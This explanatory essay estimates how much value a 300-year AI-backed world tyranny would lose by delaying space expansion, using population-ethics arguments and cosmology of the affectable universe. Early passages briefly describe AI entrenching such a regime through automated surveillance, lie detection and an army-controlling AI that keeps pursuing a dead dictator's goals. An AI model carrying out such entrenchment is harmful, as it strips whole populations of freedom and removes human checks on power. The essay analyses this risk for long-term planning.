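# What centuries of delayed space expansion under an AI-backed tyranny would cost the long-term future

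## The question, and the cosmology needed to answer it

Some philosophers think that civilisation could one day spread to other stars and eventually to other galaxies, and that most of the people who ever live might live there. If so, delaying expansion would reduce the resources civilisation could ever use, because stars burn through their fuel while nobody uses the light, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A world tyranny that holds on to power with the help of artificial intelligence could cause a long delay. If such a tyranny forbade expansion for some centuries and then fell, how much of the long-term future would be lost because of the delay?

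AI matters to this question because it might remove the forces that have brought down past tyrannies. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, identifies three: competition from other states, resistance at home, and the difficulty of transferring power when a leader dies or steps down. A regime with much better AI than its rivals could dominate them. Automated surveillance and lie detection could expose a resistance movement before it grew. An AI system controlling the army could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator died.

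### A regime that lasts 300 years

In the 300-year case, a world regime that AI keeps in power blocks all expansion beyond the solar system for 300 years, then falls. The regime governs everyone, so no independent state can launch ships, and it blocks automated probes as well as crewed ships. After the fall, civilisation recovers fully, with knowledge, institutions and values returning to where they would have been without the regime. The only lasting effect is that every departure happens 300 years later than it otherwise would.

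The case simplifies by assuming that a 300-year regime delays space expansion by the full 300 years. That holds only if people would otherwise have been leaving from the start, or if the regime also freezes the technology they would need. If interstellar travel were 200 years off anyway, and research continued under the regime, the delay would be only 100 years.

The 300-year case also assumes that the tyranny does no lasting damage to the civilisation that follows it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a hypothetical world government that locks in more authoritarian control and so lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a fallen tyranny did similar lasting damage, about 5% of the future's value would be lost however short the tyranny had been, and we wouldn't need cosmology to see that the loss was serious. The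 300-year case excludes such damage to isolate the loss caused by delay.

### Why it matters that the regime ends

An existential catastrophe is an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", in the standard wording from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also focuses on lost potential, which he says means getting locked into a bad set of futures. One kind he lists is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Lock-in here means that a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent.

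A tyranny that never ends fits both descriptions, but the 300-year tyranny fits neither, however cruel it is, because nearly all the potential may still be there when it falls. Under an endless regime, the loss grows every century until almost nothing of the future remains. If the 300-year regime has no lasting effects, the loss is limited to those 300 years plus whatever resources burned up or moved out of reach in the meantime.

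In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) shows how much permanence matters in deciding whether an event is an existential catastrophe. One definition she considers is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the threshold for "large", though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She then imagines an AI-assisted takeover of the whole world that looks permanent. People at the time would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they would have been wrong if the dictatorship turned out to be short-lived.

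A temporary tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe if the definition uses expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. If everyone had good reason to expect a takeover to be permanent, it would remove most of the future's expected value on the day it happened, even if the regime fell 300 years later. That seems a sensible way to judge a threat in advance, but the definition based on actual loss is the right one for working out how much value a delay lost once it is over.

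People living under the regime might have no way of knowing whether it would ever end. In an example Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a resistance movement keeps hoping, which is rational given its evidence, while only the dictatorship's inner core knows that AI has made the regime permanent. A regime's prospects can also change over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who secures power for only 10 years, uses them to find ways of holding on for 20 more, and within those 20 reaches artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), after which the rule need never end. So "300 years, then it falls" is a stipulation about the outcome, which nobody could infer from observing a regime in its first century.

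### The suffering and the delay

A tyranny that eventually ended and left no lasting damage would still do harm by making people suffer and by delaying space expansion. The suffering could be immense. 80,000 Hours estimates that the great totalitarian crimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, perhaps more than 100 million. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived 75 years, about 50 billion would spend some or all of their lives under a 300-year world regime.

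Even so, on views that add up value over the whole future, the delay looks like the main harm. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, about 200 times the number of people who would ever live under the regime. If those potential lives are given full weight, the delay is far worse than the oppression, unless a life under tyranny is also counted as enormously worse than a good life is good.

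This ranking is an inference that Bostrom does not draw himself. He was estimating the value lost to delay from any cause, and his paper does not discuss tyranny. His argument, he says, requires a way of valuing outcomes that does not count one person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist or because it comes later. The total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, regardless of who has it or when, meets both conditions. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating additional people does not count in itself. Someone who holds that view may well think the suffering was the main harm.

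The title of Bostrom's paper can also mislead. According to the online reference entry *astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed, such as when extinction cuts off the future. That is the loss from never expanding, which is much larger than the loss from expanding late.

### Huge in number, tiny as a share

The absolute loss from a delay is counted in galaxies, stars or lives. The fractional loss is the share of the future's attainable value that the delay removes. Following Greaves, we can measure the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. A fractional loss of 1% is then one hundredth as bad as extinction today.

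If a civilisation of a trillion people would last a billion years, losing 300 of those years would mean an absolute loss of 300 trillion person-years and a fractional loss of 300 in a billion, or 0.00003%. If the civilisation were a million times more populous, the absolute loss would be a million times larger, but the fraction would stay the same because the total would grow by the same factor. A larger estimate of how many people the cosmos could hold therefore increases the absolute loss from a delay without increasing the share of the future that is lost. In this example, the fraction changes only if the civilisation's lifespan changes. Over ten billion years, it would be a tenth as large.

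Which of the two numbers matters depends on the comparison. The benefits of shortening a tyranny and of reducing the chance of extinction both scale with the size of the future, so the size cancels and only the fraction is needed to compare them. In the example, the 300-year delay is as bad as a 1-in-3.3-million chance of immediate extinction. The absolute number is needed when comparing the delay with something that does not scale with the future, such as the harm to people now alive. On the total view, the loss from delay can far outweigh that harm.

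There is no agreed line between a negligible fraction and a meaningful one, but two proposed thresholds can serve as guides. Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe is somewhere between 50% and 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a much wider category of "grand challenges", events around which our decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In the simple example above, a 300-year delay would reach 0.1% only if the civilisation lasted no more than 300,000 years.

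### Two ways to model the loss

The trillion-person example is a flow model, in which civilisation produces value each year until a fixed end date, so each year of delay loses a year of value. If the rate is constant, a delay of *d* years out of *T* removes the fraction *d/T*. The lost years are the final ones, because a late start pushes the whole history back while the end stays fixed. This matters if civilisation is still growing at that point. If its output rose with the cube of time, as it might for a settled region spreading outward at a steady speed, the fraction lost would be 1 − (1 − *d/T*)⁴, or roughly four times *d/T*. For a 300-year delay in a billion-year future, that is still only about one part in a million.

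The flow model's results depend on the end being fixed. A civilisation might instead be limited by its supply of matter and energy, which it could use early or late to the same effect. In a stock model, value therefore depends on how much matter is ever reached, not on when. In an invented example, a million galaxies are in reach, each worth the same whenever anyone arrives. If one of them passes out of reach every century, a 300-year delay loses three galaxies, or 0.0003% of the total. If none does, the delay loses nothing. If *N* is the number of galaxies still reachable by someone who leaves at a given date, the fractional loss is 1 − *N*(late start)/*N*(early start).

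The flow model needs an end date for the future, and the stock model needs the rate at which resources disappear. For galaxies, that rate comes from cosmology. Stars complicate this somewhat because they are a stock of fuel that burns down whether or not anyone is there.

### Expanding space and the limit of reach

Distant galaxies are receding from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. Cosmologists track the expansion with the scale factor *a*(*t*), the scale of space at time *t* relative to today. In the most widely accepted model, ΛCDM, dark energy makes the expansion accelerate. The scale factor will approach exponential growth, doubling every 12 billion years.

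Gravity shields some things from this. Ord's picture is of two weights on the rubber sheet with a spring between them: if the spring is strong enough, the weights stay the same distance apart while the sheet stretches underneath. Planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies hold together in this way. Our own galaxy is bound to the 54 other members of the Local Group, and those will remain within reach through any delay measured in centuries. Everything outside the group is drifting away. By Ord's calculation, in around 150 billion years even light will be unable to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbouring group, and from then on the group will be cut off from affecting anything else. (Two earlier estimates that he cites are 100 and 175 billion years.)

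Because ordinary distances keep growing, it is easier to work with comoving distance, which factors the expansion out: it is the ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away will be 20 billion light years away once space has doubled in scale, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion. On a map drawn this way distant galaxies keep roughly fixed positions, and what changes is the progress of anything travelling between them. Each light year on the map takes longer to cross as the space it represents stretches, so a ray of light appears to slow down. Light that leaves at time *t*₀ covers, over all future time, the comoving distance

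∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from *t*₀ to infinity,

where *c* is the speed of light. Since *a*(*t*) ends up growing exponentially, the integral adds up to a finite number. There are galaxies that the light will never reach, however long it travels.

Light leaving here now can eventually reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord proposed calling the sphere with that radius the "affectable universe". Cosmologists call its boundary the event horizon, though they usually define it by which present events we will eventually be able to see. The affectable universe holds less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Some of the galaxies in the affectable universe are receding from us faster than light. A signal sent from here at the Big Bang could have reached 62.9 billion light years, and today's affectable universe has about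 2% of the volume within that distance.

A later departure leaves out the earliest part of the integral, so the sphere shrinks with every year of waiting, and the galaxies nearest its edge become unreachable first. Light sets the outer limit, but ships would be slower, so people could settle a smaller region than they could signal.

All of this assumes that ΛCDM is right. Two decades of observations have supported the model and fixed its parameters to within about 1%, but Ord cautions that it is not settled science and that some evidence casts doubt on it. If a better theory did not include accelerating expansion, these limits might not apply. In a universe where the integral never levelled off, no galaxy would pass permanently beyond the reach of light, and a delay would lose only what burned or decayed while people waited.

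## Bostrom's 2003 count of lives lost for every second of delay

Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* by observing that, even now, "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms", wasting energy that an advanced civilisation could have used to support people living worthwhile lives. To measure the waste, he estimates how many people the stars in our region could support at one time. Each second of delay means one less second of life for each of those people, and he adds up the lost seconds and converts the total into whole lives.

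Bostrom bases his count on the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes our Local Group. He estimates that it contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.

### Minds running on computers

The larger of his two counts supposes that future people would be minds running on computers powered by the stars. Bostrom takes it that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He cites Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) for this figure, which assumes advanced molecular nanotechnology (machinery built with atomic precision). For the processing power of a human brain he uses 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, citing among others his own earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He thinks that simulating convincing surroundings for each mind would add little. The sum is then

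10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds.

This is the number of minds that could exist at the same time. Bostrom presents it as the number of lives lost per century of delay, which is right if a life lasts about 100 years, an assumption he doesn't state. A century contains about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which he rounds to 10²⁹.

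A rough check makes the 10⁴² figure look less extravagant than it sounds. It allows 10²⁵ minds per star. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so each mind around a star like the Sun would have about 40 watts to run on, around twice what a human brain uses. The count doesn't require computers that are more energy-efficient than brains. It is so large because it assumes that nearly all of a star's light is used, whereas Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's.

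It is harder to check whether a simulated brain would have any experiences. If it had none, the 10³⁸ minds would have no well-being to lose.

### Biological people

Bostrom's second count avoids that problem by counting only biological humans. He supposes that an average star could support ten billion (10¹⁰) of them, somewhat more than the present population of Earth. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and more than 10¹³ lives would be lost for each second of delay. He offers no argument for the ten billion figure. Many stars may have no habitable planet, in which case people there would have to live in artificial habitats.

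The two counts differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. A gap that large would undermine most calculations, but Bostrom accepts it because he only needs to show that the loss is huge, and even the smaller count does that.

### An earlier estimate from entropy

Bostrom also mentions an earlier and much larger estimate, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. It comes from *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, who considered the same supercluster but based his estimate on the minimum energy needed to process one bit of information at a given temperature. He took the supercluster to be as bright as 10¹² Suns and its computers to run at 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space. A century of starlight would then provide enough energy to process 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. He assumed that a civilisation would turn a tenth of the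 energy into useful work, then divided by 10²³ bits per person to get about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes.

Bostrom sets this estimate aside because it assumes that all the lost entropy could have been put to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. That assumption is too optimistic for the lower bound he wanted. His description is slightly unfair, since Ćirković counted only a tenth of the energy. But Ćirković did assume that this tenth would power as much computing as physics permits, so the objection largely stands.

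The last step of the entropy estimate also has a units error. A human body giving off 100 or 200 watts at room temperature produces roughly 10²³ bits of entropy every second, so dividing by 10²³ bits gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ seconds of life per century of delay, not 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives. That is about 1.6 × 10³⁷ lives of 100 years each, which is less than the 10³⁸ lives in the estimate Bostrom used instead.

In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the paper, Ćirković warns that too much caution about settling space may deprive humanity of a "substantial fraction" of all the experience it could have had. His calculation doesn't support this, because he never estimates the total.

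### The delay compared with life under the regime

In the 300-year case, Bostrom's counts come to 3 × 10³⁸ lives lost if minds can run on computers and 3 × 10²³ if only biological people count. These losses are easier to compare with the oppression in life-years (years lived by one person). If ten billion people are alive at any time under the regime, they live a total of 3 × 10¹² life-years under it over the 300 years.

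| | Digital minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at one time around each star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Alive at one time in the supercluster | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |
| Lives lost in the 300-year case | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Life-years lost in the 300-year case | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Life-years lived under the regime | 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² |

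Even on the biological count, the delay forfeits ten trillion times as many life-years as people live under the regime. That ratio is the number of stars in the supercluster, because the comparison assumes ten billion people on Earth and ten billion around every other star. A millisecond of delay would forfeit about as many life-years as people live during the 300 years of tyranny.

This is why the delay is the main loss on the total view. For the oppression to be worse, an average year under the regime would have to be more than ten trillion times as bad as a year of a good life is good. The ranking does not depend heavily on Bostrom's exact figures. If people only ever settled a thousand stars, the delay would still prevent a thousand times as many life-years as were lived under the regime. At that scale, though, someone who gives great weight to extreme suffering could reasonably disagree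 with the ranking.

The comparison also assumes that the lost lives would have been worth living. Bostrom considers this assumption undemanding, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably also provide the minimum conditions for a good life. The comparison also counts people who will never exist if expansion starts late, whom a person-affecting view would exclude.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

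Bostrom argues that, for a utilitarian, the chance that expansion never happens matters far more than the date when it starts. He calculates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He therefore rejects the conclusion that his numbers seem to support, which is that speeding up technology matters more than almost anything else because bringing settlement forward by one second would create more than ten trillion lives.

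Bostrom doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a civilisation that avoids catastrophe produces value at a constant rate until a fixed date *T* years from now. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains, on average, 0.01 × *T* years' worth of value, while a delay of *D* years loses *D* years' worth. The two balance when *D* = 0.01 × *T*, so if *D* is over 10 million years, *T* must be over a billion. This fits Bostrom's statement that galaxies last for billions of years.

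A delay does harm only if civilisation survives, so the billion-year figure assumes that survival is otherwise close to certain. If the odds of survival were even, a future of half a billion years would be enough to justify Bostrom's exchange rate.

Bostrom thought we could realistically affect delays of years or decades. Three centuries is longer, but still less than 1/30,000 of 10 million years. In a future of at least a billion years, a 300-year delay loses at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the total, the same fraction as in the earlier example of a trillion people. Population size again cancels out, so the fraction is the same for digital and biological people.

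Bostrom's exchange rate also means that a long tyranny's effect on humanity's chances of survival could easily matter more than the delay. Ćirković points out that a civilisation which hasn't yet spread into space is more exposed to existential risks. If spending 300 extra years confined to the solar system raised the probability of extinction by one in a million, that would be over three times as bad as the delay itself. If the regime lowered the probability by the same amount, perhaps by preventing wars, that would more than make up for the delay. The 300-year case excludes both effects by assuming that civilisation recovers fully.

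Bostrom draws the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" from this reasoning. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the maxim, arguing that people can substantially influence the long-term future in other ways, so following it can lead to poor or even harmful decisions. That is a good reason to care about a regime's lasting effects on institutions and values, but it doesn't make the loss from delay alone any larger.

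A reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the researcher Paul Christiano with a much cruder argument that also gives a small fraction. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect its natural processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of the attainable value each year. By this estimate, a 300-year delay would lose no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of that value, a tenth of the ceiling implied by Bostrom's comparison.

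Pablo and Leo use the yearly figure to compare delay with risk. A decade of delay might lose a billionth of the attainable value, whereas a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would lose a thousandth, a million times as much. The yearly figure is only a rough expectation, because the age of the universe doesn't determine how fast its resources are disappearing now. They say the observational evidence seems consistent with it.

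### What the count leaves out

Bostrom's calculation is a flow model, which counts lives per unit of time, so his 10-million-year comparison works only if the future ends at a fixed date. If starting late also made the future end 300 years later, the only loss would be the resources that disappeared during the delay. His opening image of wasted sunlight suggests there would be some such loss, but his figures don't include the share of the stars' fuel that would burn in that time.

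He also leaves out the time it would take to settle the supercluster, which is roughly 100 million light years across. Even ships travelling at nearly the speed of light would need tens of millions of years to reach its far side. The population would be far below 10²³ when expansion begins, so starting one second later would not immediately mean ten trillion fewer lives.

Ćirković assumes that settlement would follow essentially the same path whenever it began, because filling the supercluster would be quick compared with the large-scale changes in its matter. On that assumption, a 300-year delay shifts the whole path by 300 years, so the loss is 300 years of a fully settled supercluster at the end. Bostrom's number of lost lives is therefore right as long as settlement finishes before the end date.

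The slow start slightly lowers the total against which the loss is measured. Suppose that filling the supercluster took 100 million years of a billion-year future, with the number of occupied stars rising as the cube of time. Those first 100 million years would yield as much as 25 million years at the full rate, so the whole future would be equivalent to 925 million years at that rate. The fraction lost to a 300-year delay would rise from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

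Leaving out everything beyond the supercluster makes a bigger difference. Bostrom says in a footnote that the supercluster holds only a small part of the resources people could use. He stops there because it is big enough to make his point, and because another civilisation is more likely to have settled parts of a larger region first. Another Forum entry, by Pablo, reports a later estimate of Bostrom's that humanity could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. That is 100,000 to 10 million times as many as in the supercluster.

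Dividing Bostrom's 2003 count by an estimate of the total for all those stars does not give a meaningful fractional loss. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), puts that total at no less than about 10⁸⁵ computer operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ human lives. Dividing 3 × 10³⁸ by 10⁵⁸ gives 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the 2003 count covers one supercluster, while the later estimate covers everything within reach and assumes more efficient computers.

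Adding the more distant stars also weakens the claim that the loss is "at most" 3 × 10⁻⁷. In a billion years, even light can cross less than a thousandth of the affectable universe by volume. A civilisation spreading at a steady speed would therefore still be growing at the end of a billion-year future, and a 300-year delay would make it lose its most populous 300 years. As in the earlier flow example, the loss would be about four times larger, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With the same steady growth over 100 billion years, the fraction would fall to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Over that long, however, the number of stars within reach also depends on when the ships leave, and Bostrom's count does not include the loss of galaxies that recede out of reach before then.

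## Galaxies that pass out of reach during the delay

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord calculates how many galaxies would pass out of reach during a delay. If the standard ΛCDM model is right, a 300-year delay would lose roughly a thousand galaxies, or one part in 18 million of everything now within reach.

### How fast the affectable universe shrinks

Ord gets the affectable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years by subtraction. Of the 62.9 billion light years that light from the Big Bang can ever cover on the comoving map, it has covered 46.4 billion so far. Light leaving Earth today slows down exactly as the older light does from now on, so it can cover only what remains. In symbols,

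*r*ₐ(*t*) = *D* − *d*(*t*),

where *r*ₐ is the radius of the affectable universe at time *t*, *D* is the greatest distance light can ever travel and *d*(*t*) is the distance it has travelled since the Big Bang.

At time *t* light crosses 1/*a*(*t*) light years of the map each year. The scale factor *a* is 1 today by definition, so the affectable radius is now shrinking by one light year a year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, which means that a small fractional loss of radius produces three times that fractional loss of volume:

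3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. Over 300 years it comes to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.0000055%. Matter is spread fairly evenly on these scales, so the same fraction of the galaxies passes out of reach.

Ord converts the fraction into a number of galaxies using a published estimate of 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space a million light years across. This gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is uncertain. He puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. At that rate, a 300-year delay would put about 900 galaxies out of reach. Applying the fraction directly gives about 950 for a total of 17.5 billion galaxies and about 1,100 for 20 billion. Astronomers may yet find many more small, faint galaxies, which would raise the number lost but not the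 fraction.

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so the galaxies that a 300-year delay would put permanently out of reach contain between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ stars. That is at least five times the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's supercluster.

These are averages, and the actual losses would come in clumps. Galaxies that gravity holds together in a cluster leave the affectable universe at about the same time, and the Virgo cluster, the nearest large one, has around 1,000 galaxies. Losing one cluster of that size would equal three centuries of losses at the average rate.

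### Longer delays

Ord's table of delays, with the 300-year case added at the top, shows how long a civilisation could wait before the loss became large.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.0000055% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
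| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

For delays of up to about 100 million years, the number of galaxies lost is nearly proportional to the length of the delay. A delay of about 50 million years loses 1% of the reachable galaxies. By 150 billion years, only the Local Group is still within reach.

The regime's delay is far too short to reach the thresholds from the first section. Expansion would have to stall for about 5.5 million years, or 18,000 times as long as the regime lasts, before 0.1% of the reachable galaxies were lost, the level at which *Beyond Existential Risk* would call something a grand challenge. It would have to stall for nearly 4 billion years before half of them were lost, the lower of Greaves's two thresholds for an existential catastrophe.

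In *The Precipice*, Ord thinks the loss of entire galaxies every year should not push humanity towards "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the relative loss, which he again puts at about one part in five billion a year. This is close to Christiano's crude guess of one part in 10 billion.

### The last galaxies anyone would have reached

If two flashes of light are sent in the same direction 300 years apart, the earlier one is 300 light years ahead when the later one leaves. Both slow down at the same rate on the comoving map, so the gap between them on the map stays at 300 light years forever. The earlier flash approaches a limit 16.5 billion light years away, and the later one approaches a limit 300 light years short of that. A 300-year delay therefore puts any galaxies in the shell between those limits out of reach.

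But the gap in arrival times keeps growing. Once space has stretched to five times its present scale, 300 light years on the map are 1,500 light years of actual distance, so the later flash then arrives 1,500 years after the earlier one. By Ord's calculation, light leaving now would reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. It would take about 300 billion years to reach the outermost 300 light years.

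The galaxies lost to a 300-year delay are the ones that people would have reached last. A stock model counts them the same as any others, so it overstates this part of the loss if galaxies are worth less to a civilisation that arrives after many of their stars have burned out.

### Ships slower than light

Ord shows that a ship travelling at a constant fraction *f* of the speed of light can reach *f* times as far as light can. At half the speed of light, the limit is 8.25 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the ship can reach only an eighth as many galaxies as light can.

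The fraction of reachable galaxies lost to a delay is the same at any ship speed. A ship at half the speed of light loses half a light year of reach for each year of waiting, but its total reach is also half as large. For a ship travelling at a fraction *f* of the speed of light, the share of reachable volume lost each year is 3*f* ÷ (*f* × 16.5 billion), and the *f* cancels. The table below applies this rate to the 300-year case, starting from 20 billion galaxies.

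| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Galaxies lost in 300 years | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 billion | about 1,100 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | about 140 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 20 million | about 1 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2% | 160,000 | about 0.01 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

At 2% of light speed, a 300-year delay would most likely put no galaxies out of reach. In that case, the last column is an average over many possible starting points.

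Ord stops at 2% of light speed because a slower ship could not travel far enough for the uneven distribution of matter to average out. Cosmologists often treat the universe as uniform above about 300 million light years, and 2% of the 16.5 billion light years reachable at light speed is 330 million. At lower speeds, the loss depends on which galaxies happen to lie near the edge of the ship's range. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a ship from Earth could not escape the Milky Way, so a delay would put no further galaxies out of reach.

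The expansion of space also gradually slows anything with mass relative to the galaxies it passes, so a ship would have to keep its engines running to maintain its speed, or stop along the way and accelerate again. Ord argues that frequent stops would add little time to the journey, because galaxies are typically millions of light years apart and a ship would spend far longer coasting between them than preparing for the next leg.

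### A launch to every galaxy at once

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes a scheme without these stops. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens by showing that a civilisation like ours could send a probe to every galaxy within reach using technology compatible with known physics.

The plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where other machines turn it into mirrors and power stations. These send energy back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up and more power stations can be built. If turning rock into working equipment takes five years, the machines would finish taking Mercury apart in about 31 years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures most of its light.

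The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a machine of about 30 grams that can copy itself from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg base the weight partly on living things such as acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and contain everything needed to grow an oak that makes more acorns. On arrival, the probe uses a rocket to slow down, lands on an asteroid or planet, and starts building. Its descendants build another swarm and spread to the rest of that galaxy.

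Dust is the main danger on the way. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude from estimates of the amount of dust between galaxies that sending 40 probes to each galaxy would be enough for one to get through. At the lower speeds, they allow two probes per galaxy.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time needed to launch them all | Galaxies lost in the 300-year case |
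|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | about 6 |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | about 40 |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | about 230 |

The launch times assume that the swarm's entire output goes into the guns. Six hours is the longest of them, hence the title.

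Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that fewer galaxies are reachable than Ord does at the same speeds, because they use an older count that includes only bright galaxies and because they assume that probes coast the whole way, slowing down as space expands. A coasting probe launched at half the speed of light covers only about 4 billion light years, half as far as a ship that maintains its speed.

The last column of the table shows the fraction lost by waiting, which they do not calculate. Their trajectories and values for the expansion give a loss of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ at all three speeds, so Ord's fraction still holds even if ships cannot maintain a constant speed.

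The scheme shows what physics may allow, and parts of it are optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg say their claim to be conservative is weakest for the fission rocket, which they assume would extract 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. The 30-gram payload matters more. They also consider a 500-tonne self-copying machine, based on a cautious design from 1980. Launching machines of that size would take the swarm's full output for 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket, so even the shortest launch would last longer than the 300-year regime.

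### How little extra speed would make up for the delay

A civilisation can make up for leaving late by travelling faster, because a ship's reach is its speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, multiplied by the distance light could reach if it left at the same time. A 300-year wait shortens that distance by 300 parts in 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so ships would need to be faster by the same fraction to reach as many galaxies as before. For a ship at half the speed of light, that is an extra 2.7 metres per second.

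Ord says a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. A third of that improvement would actually be enough, because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of speed. He applies the same test to improvements in what civilisation does in each galaxy and in its chance of surviving until launch.

This is a good defence of waiting when people use the time to prepare, but a much weaker one in the 300-year case. If the regime freezes research, ships that leave after its fall are no faster than ships that would have left before it, so nothing offsets the lost galaxies. Even if research continues, the extra speed counts in the regime's favour only if a free civilisation would not have achieved it. Free people could have launched early and sent faster ships later to overtake the first. The calculation does show that the loss is small, since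 an improvement too slight for most engineers to notice would cancel it.

The speed of light limits how much delay faster ships could make up for. Ships that already travelled at 99% of that speed could gain at most another 1% or so. That would be far more than enough to make up for a delay of three centuries, but not for one of a billion years.

### The evidence that dark energy is changing

All these figures depend on the assumption that dark energy, which makes the universe's expansion accelerate, keeps a constant density, as it does in ΛCDM. Since 2024, astronomers have found signs that it may be weakening.

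The strongest evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures the distances of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. Astronomers use that distance as a ruler. They measure how long it appears at different stages of cosmic history to work out how fast space was expanding at each one.

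They describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A constant density corresponds to *w* = −1. To allow for change they usually write

*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *w*₀ is the value today and *w*ₐ describes how it has changed as space expanded. ΛCDM is the special case in which *w*₀ is −1 and *w*ₐ is zero.

In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) analysed three years of observations of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (extremely bright centres of distant galaxies). On their own, the DESI data favoured changing dark energy at only 1.7σ. σ measures how surprising a result would be if ΛCDM were true. A 3σ result would occur by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually wait for 5σ, about once in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery. When the team added measurements of the cosmic microwave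 background, the radiation left over from the early universe, the figure rose to 3.1σ. Also adding data on exploding stars, which astronomers use to gauge distance, gave 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on which of three datasets they used.

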